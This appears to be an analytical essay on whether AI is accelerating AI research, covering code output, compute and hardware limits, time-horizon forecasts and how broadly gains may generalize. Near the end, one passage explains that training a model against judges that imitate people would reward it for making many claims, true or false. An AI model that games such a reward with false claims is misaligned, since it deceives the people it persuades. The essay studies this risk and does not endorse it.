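Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

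According to The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

These two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that research effort must double each year to keep progress steady. If hiring multiplies effort by 1.4 and AI multiplies it by another 1.4, AI supplies half of the increase, but the pace stays the same when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind than those in the October report, but he gave no number, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index.

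The findings about Google DeepMind and Anthropic are easier to compare, since both rest mainly on how fast a company's capability index rose. Both can be true, because two companies can progress differently and their indexes may weight abilities differently. But AI wrote most of the code at both companies and only one accelerated, so automating most coding is evidently not enough to speed up progress.

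### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Research might speed up much less, for example in a ten-week project where each step has to wait for the one before.

| Step | Before AI | Coding ten times faster | Coding and planning ten times faster |
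|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| Planning and analysis | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| Running experiments | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| Speed-up | – | 1.6x | 2.2x |

Making coding ten times faster speeds up the project only 1.6 times, and instant coding would speed it up only 1.7 times. Once AI also does the planning and analysis, experiments take up nearly all the remaining time. Finishing them sooner requires faster chips, more chips or smaller experiments.

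In this example, the team would also write only 1.6 times as much code, because each project needs the same amount. Anthropic's eightfold increase must therefore include code that people would not have written before, and its effect on research depends on how useful that extra code is.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates this with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

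Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8x. The estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, provided researchers divide their time sensibly. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

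The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the line count. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for wordiness in the middle of that range would cut the estimate to about 2x. Some of the new code is also barely useful. METR's staff now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. But Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness probably explains little of the later rise. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x per researcher.

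Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models are far better now, but METR can no longer easily repeat the trial, because developers don't want to work without AI.

### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could still help by choosing them well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separates research judgement from programming skill.

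Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. About three doublings since then would mean that the best models in December 2025 were about 0.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts.

This is direct evidence that AI can do something that would help on fixed hardware, since a company that learns as much from half the experiments has in effect doubled its research chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and each must be short and use little enough computing power to be attempted dozens of times. That makes them different from choosing what a company should investigate over the next year, where results may take months to arrive. The recruited experts may also know less about training frontier models than the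 staff who do it daily.

### How much of the speed-up needs more chips

Kwa's estimate of 2.5x per researcher seems too low to explain a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra reasons that since training compute did not grow faster than before, better algorithms must have supplied all the extra progress, so algorithmic progress sped up by perhaps 2x to 3x. If labour and experiments matter equally and experimental compute gets no extra boost, researchers must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10x because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

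More compute for experiments could explain the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that does not cover experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

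software progress = constant × (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both rise 2.5-fold, progress also speeds up 2.5-fold. That is within Cotra's range and requires a productivity gain no larger than Kwa estimates. If compute stays the same, labour has to rise 5.3-fold to produce the same speed-up.

In the first case, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, and 55% of that leaves about 44% for AI's direct contribution. Without the extra research compute, AI would have raised Anthropic's pace by roughly 40% instead of 70%.

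Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the true split could be quite different. If research compute grew no faster than before, METR's 80% stands. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Figures for research compute before and after October 2025 would do much to settle the question.

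If the stock of chips were frozen, AI agents would also compete with experiments for computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.65 if experimental compute stays the same. If the agents took a fifth of the chips used for experiments, that factor would fall to about 1.5. Better judgement would speed up progress further, by another factor of about 1.45 if the 2.3-fold advantage in *TasteVal* applied to all of a company's experiments.

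Without hardware growth, those gains would start from a lower base, because Anthropic's old pace depended partly on ever larger training runs. By Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, algorithmic efficiency supplied only about 45% of the growth in effective compute, so it would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast just to make up for the lost hardware growth. The two speed-ups above, 1.5x and 1.45x, multiply to almost exactly that, but only if AI's advantage on eight test tasks holds across a whole company, which is a generous assumption. As ideas got harder to find, AI would also have to keep improving researchers' productivity to maintain even that pace.

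## How much would progress slow if hardware growth slowed?

Hardware was still growing fast in late 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was rising about 2.5x a year. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. The Colossus 1 site in Memphis held the record at the start of that period, with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million in July 2026.

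The data centres under construction suggest slower growth. On a list that Epoch AI published in June 2026, no data centre passes 1.1 million H100 equivalents until October 2027, and the largest planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, has 3.7 million. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million by then. The plans imply a doubling time of about ten months from July 2026. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may announce bigger sites and can spread a training run over several sites.

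### What could hold hardware back

Bigger projects take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for more compute at each level of investment.

| Main bottleneck | Developer's compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
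| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time an expansion takes. This slows growth because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year, a rate that would have brought it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for longer waits, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

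So far, OpenAI's spending on compute has not shown the slowdown. It was growing 3x a year in late 2026, faster than the 2.2x in the forecast. Builders can also finish data centers faster than usual, as xAI did when it built Colossus 1 in 122 days.

Longer training runs have been another source of growth, and this one has a natural limit. Epoch AI found that the time frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start now or wait for better chips and methods. If the two together improve by a factor of 4.05 a year (1.35 for chips times 3 for algorithms), a run of T years that ends on that date achieves effective compute in proportion to

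T × 4.05^(−T)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers used more chips per run. If chips stopped improving, developers would gain less by waiting to start a run, so the best length would rise to about 11 months. This would add a small amount of compute, and only once.

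Electricity has not stopped the largest projects yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven, so newer chips do about 1.4x more computing per watt each year. If chips stopped improving, power would have to grow 3.3x a year instead of 2.3x to sustain the same growth in computing capacity. Local opposition can also delay or block a site, though a developer may be able to build elsewhere.

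Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory), not the processors themselves, limited chip production in 2025.

Money may be the firmest limit on hardware growth. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Five large cloud companies were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

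OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, a combined share of 20% becomes about 80% in five years. After that, continuing to quadruple would require total investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which the world could afford only if AI had greatly accelerated economic growth. Unless that happens, You expects the companies' compute growth to slow within a few years, but does not expect progress to stop.

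### Growth to 2030, or a slowdown after 2028

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that present trends can probably last until the end of the decade. By 2030, the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. AI companies' revenue had been tripling each year and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Investment on this scale would make sense if AI could automate a substantial part of the economy. Single training runs used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, so they could grow faster than the total for some time. Developers could spread the demand for power by training at several sites at once, and supplement scarce text with synthetic data.

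According to the report, algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. It gives three credible reasons for a departure from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress.

Vladimir Nesov makes a more sceptical forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, and its site in Abilene, Texas, would have about 160 times as much computing power in 2026, which is growth of 3.55x a year. The cost of a leading training system was rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then.

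Once spending levels off, growth would come only from better chips, at about 1.4x a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years. That second increase would also help less, because natural text would have run out. Mixture-of-experts models make the text shortage worse. A model that uses one thirty-second of its parameters for each token learns best from about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model.

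Nesov's forecast that Abilene would match about 1.1 million H100s in 2026 was close to Epoch AI's figure of 1 million for November. His long-run figure of 1.4x a year is easier to dispute. One commenter expected about 1.56x a year from better chips and larger production, partly because chip makers' profit margins should shrink when demand stops rising. Nesov replied that eliminating those margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years.

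Both forecasts could be right, since they mostly cover different years. They differ for 2029 and 2030, and which is right for those years depends on whether AI revenue is enough to cover the cost of AI's expansion.

### What a slowdown does to effective compute

Effective compute has grown about 11x a year, which is the product of gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. If spending stopped growing but chips still improved 1.5x a year and algorithms 3x, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year. If chips stopped improving as well, it would grow 3x a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years instead of 2.9.

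This treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. The opposite extreme is the assumption of Whitfill and colleagues, who use the economists' equation for the discovery of ideas with experimental compute, E, as the only input:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

Algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a steady rate only if growth in E exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when A's logarithmic growth rate is λ/β times E's. If compute growth halves, efficiency growth eventually halves too.

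The table compares the two extremes. It assumes experimental compute has grown as fast as training compute, at 3.75x a year (1.5x from better chips times 2.5x from spending).

| | Efficiency improves 3x a year regardless | Efficiency growth depends on compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips continue as before | 11x a year | 11x a year |
| Spending stops growing, chips still improve | 4.5x | 2.1x |
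| Chips stop improving too | 3x | falls towards 1x |

In the middle row, a thousandfold gain takes 4.6 years under the first assumption and 9.3 under the second. The difference is largest in the bottom row. If β is 1, efficiency with constant compute rises by the same absolute amount each year, so it would improve 6.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

The slowdown would not be immediate. With β at 1 and a starting rate of 3x a year, the growth rate of efficiency halves after about 11 months. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the slowdown would take two or three years, partly because they would learn to use their existing resources better. Companies also need time to learn how to train on much larger clusters. The commenter therefore expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be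 obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

### The forecast for longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues use this relationship to forecast time horizons. They assume that time horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, A × C. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, we can replace the growth of A with λ/β times that rate:

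growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, both time horizon and compute grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that is possible only if γ was constant, so time horizon must be proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. The estimate of γ from the Llama and Qwen models is 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes time horizon 2.8 times as long. If γ stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizon.

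One projection uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. It estimates that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that would have come two years after that date takes four years instead, a delay of two years. One that would have come after six years takes twelve, a delay of six.

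Whitfill and colleagues tested two changes to the model. When they counted human researchers as well as experiments, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. When they let γ fall as compute rises, which the levelling off in their data suggests may happen, the delays became much longer, increasing from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

The model's main assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, since no amount of AI labour could make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the forecast to hold only until such an explosion begins, if one does. Their result is therefore not evidence against an explosion.

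### What the time horizons of 2026 show

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it measures time horizons. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of them, and the times of their successful attempts determine each task's length. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

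According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the long-run trend of time horizon doubling every seven months implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November with longer tasks, found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also found that time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports both findings from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

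Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 10x a year, compared with 3.3x under the old trend. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research and training compute had grown at nearly the same rate as its time horizon. If their model were exactly right, compute growth would have had to speed up to roughly 10x a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, so something other than faster growth in total compute must have lengthened time horizons.

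Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that yearly gains on its capabilities index rose from about 8 points to about 15 in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. If reinforcement learning is the cause, part of the acceleration is temporary, because developers can raise it from a tiny share of training compute to a large one only once. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It had not dropped by November 2026, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up research.

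The acceleration makes the published dates obsolete. At the recent pace, the time horizon would grow from one working week to one working month, about 167 hours, by mid-2027, before the expected slowdown in compute. It would exceed 500 hours by the start of 2028. If its growth rate then halved, it would reach a full working year in early 2029 instead of summer 2028. That is a delay of about seven months, compared with years for the same kind of slowdown in the original forecast. But the delay would be much longer if reinforcement learning stopped providing an extra boost around the same time.

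METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would shift the date of a milestone by about four months at the recent pace.

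Doubling an AI's time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the acceleration since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

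Forecasts based mainly on compute have missed some advances. In 2025, *AI in 2030* gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, long before training compute had grown a thousandfold, as the report projected it would by 2030.

### GPT-5 and other models trained with less

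OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the much more capable GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 probably took about 10^26 FLOP to train, if the estimate that it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute is right. Nesov puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27. By these estimates, GPT-5 used between a third and a fortieth of GPT-4.5's training compute.

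This is good evidence that the frontier can advance for a while without larger training runs, but poor evidence about what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, was a reasoning model, so it used more compute to answer a question. OpenAI may also have trained it partly on the output of larger models. The company also had far more compute for experiments, since its stock grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Most of that compute isn't counted in the figure for a final training run.

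Chinese developers work with fewer and weaker chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly a fiftieth of the compute of the Grok 4 run. Yet Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Effective compute grows 11x a year, so a lag of that length corresponds to a little over a quarter of the leaders' effective compute, a much smaller gap than the difference in chips suggests.

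However, following is easier than leading, and if the leaders slowed down, the followers might catch up and then slow down too. The lag may also be longer in fields other than cybersecurity. These companies have also had new chips to work with. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, for example, doubled its computing capacity around the turn of 2026, to the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI avoids some of these complications, because Anthropic also works at the frontier and can buy the same chips. It spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet its models remained competitive. But a gap of that size equals only about four months of growth in effective compute at the usual rate, and Anthropic's own compute was growing quickly throughout.

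## Would these gains be broad enough to reach superintelligence?

We can't tell from forecasts of effective compute and time horizons which abilities will improve. If efficiency keeps rising on a fixed stock of chips, AI might become far cheaper to run without gaining new abilities. Or it might far surpass people in some fields, such as mathematics, but remain ordinary in others. Neither would be superintelligence, which requires an AI to outdo large organisations of experts in nearly every field.

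### Today's abilities at a thousandth of the cost

Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for a world in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a commodity. As with mechanical industrialization, the work would become standardised and customers could easily switch suppliers. AI would need no new abilities for this to happen. Their examples of what AI can do today at great expense include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting patches for them.

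Efficiency gains of 3x a year would cut the computing needed for a task about 700-fold in six years without new chips. Prices might not fall as far if customers bid against one another for scarce chips. Genewein and colleagues add that cheap AI would not be enough in contests such as cybersecurity, where each side needs a model at least as good as its opponent's. Tasks that still need a person would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

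### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

AI already far exceeds most experts in parts of mathematics. One example concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large matrix is easy to compute, but the permanent, which changes the minus signs to plus signs, seems far harder. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which says that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix's size.

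On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a program has checked versions of both proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranks the result as the year's most important in the field so far. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of the elaborate programme of algebraic geometry that researchers had built to attack the problem.

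The same week brought a result about matrix multiplication, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026, OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that a month earlier its author had expected either a further improvement or a long period without new results, and had never thought of a proof that 2.25 was optimal.

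For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2.25 instead of 3 means a thousand times fewer steps in theory. But such methods usually have so much overhead that they are faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses, so this discovery probably won't make AI cheaper to train.

These successes were atypical. In October OpenAI published solutions to 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it failed on more than 3,000.

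AI has also become much better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that a player has to work out without instructions. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The games test something broader than mathematics, but they too have clear rules and a definite way to win.

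### Easy pictures and difficult conversations

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on a stricter measure that required a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

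*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, revealed consistent weaknesses in AI models. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects, often by only one. Longer reasoning does little for a model that misperceives what it is reasoning about. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score on a strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. Better training may do more, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on the visual questions, compared with 74% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

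The exam makes models look worse than people partly because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong and whose original version at least three of four people solved. Even so, individual people answered just 91% of the original versions correctly, and they weren't asked to repeat the test. The difference in the kinds of mistakes is more revealing. People did best on visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

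Persuasion is a very different skill, and no program can check whether an argument is convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in nearly 19,000 online conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a test with real money, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

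The AI systems won largely by writing faster. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against it. The AI's influence on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

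### Whether other fields will keep up

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can issue the reward, so the simplest prediction is that AI will improve faster in mathematics and programming than in fields such as management, politics and design. Genewein and colleagues call a more general version of this concern the evaluation problem. To keep improving beyond the human level, AI needs frequent feedback that covers all kinds of ability and remains accurate when the work is better than any person could produce. Without such feedback, self-improvement could stall, or the models could get worse.

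One reply is that habits learned on checkable problems, such as trying another approach after a failure, also help elsewhere. The 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped one model with the BoxNet task, though training on another model's solutions made Gemma worse outside mathematics. But a program can score BoxNet too, so this transfer between checkable tasks tells us little about taste or political judgement. The rapid progress on *TasteVal*, in which models choose and interpret experiments, is more relevant evidence, though the researchers could still measure how well the choices turned out.

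Another reply is that models can learn to judge results in place of people, which could save time when training a skill such as persuasion. Developers could reward a model for how much it changes people's opinions, but the conversations in the study typically lasted 14 minutes. A batch of 48 topics with 16 attempts at each, the size Khatri and colleagues used for mathematics, would take about 180 hours of people's time, and training requires many batches. A model that predicted people's reactions could supply the same reward in seconds.

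Such a judge would share the faults of the people it imitates. In the persuasion study, how strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Training on their reactions would therefore reward a model for making many claims, true or not. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to help by writing tests and assisting human graders, but they consider it an open problem to provide feedback that is both general and safe.

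Progress in fields where results can be checked could still lead indirectly to progress in other fields. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so a model that excelled only at those tasks might discover better ways to train models for everything else.

### What more thinking cannot supply

Some work depends on physical processes that take time. Suppose a group of experts needs ten years for a medical project, four for thinking and six for growing cells and following patients. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard of finishing in a tenth of the time, it would also have to cut those six years to one. It might choose better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations, but nobody can simulate a patient or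 an economy precisely enough to replace them all.

Missing information also limits what better reasoning can achieve. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning could extract more from existing measurements, but it cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

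Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more disputed limit, the abstraction barrier, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesized. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to find fundamentally new concepts by observing and testing the world, science could advance only as fast as experiments allow. The November proofs don't settle whether this barrier exists. They go far beyond what people had managed, but Aaronson notes that both end with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

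Some problems are also too hard for any realistic amount of computing. If solving a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, a million times more compute lets you handle only 20 more variables. Theorists long assumed that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, was this hard in the worst case, with a number of steps that grows as 2^(cn) for some constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI proved them wrong. The new method, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, takes roughly

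2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps. Presumed limits can therefore fall, but this one fell only in theory. If we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, the fraction multiplying n is still 0.97 for a million variables. It drops to one half only at around 10^77 variables.

Other limits have become firmer. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a near-best answer to many optimisation problems. P ≠ NP is the unproved belief that solutions to some problems are much harder to find than to check. Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. But these are worst-case results, and rough methods often work well on the cases that arise in practice.

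Human organisations face the same slow experiments, missing data and hard problems, so these limits give them no advantage over a superintelligence. The limits restrict what a superintelligence could achieve and, in fields where most of the time is spent waiting, how much faster than people it could be, but they don't prevent it from being better than human organisations.

### Whether many fast copies would be enough

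A collective can qualify as superintelligent, so Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a human, would not qualify. The persuasion study gives a small example of the advantage of speed. Its AI was no better than trained debaters when held to human speed, but beat them easily at its own speed.

The number of chips would not be the main obstacle. In line with the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, 30,000 experts working for ten years would do 300,000 person-years of work. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, does about 44 person-years of work in a year. About 7,000 such agents could therefore do that much work in one year, and OpenAI used more agents than that on the Navier–Stokes problem.

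But that equates the agents with experts, while Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person. They place a system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks between AGI and superintelligence as they define it. They also leave open whether a group of near-identical models can gain from specialising, as human experts do. The benefit of today's groups often comes from the models working in parallel.

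Running more copies of a model can't make up for an ability it lacks, either. On *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the models' shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so a vote among its copies would not fix them. Mixing models from different companies would not always help. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed on the same version.
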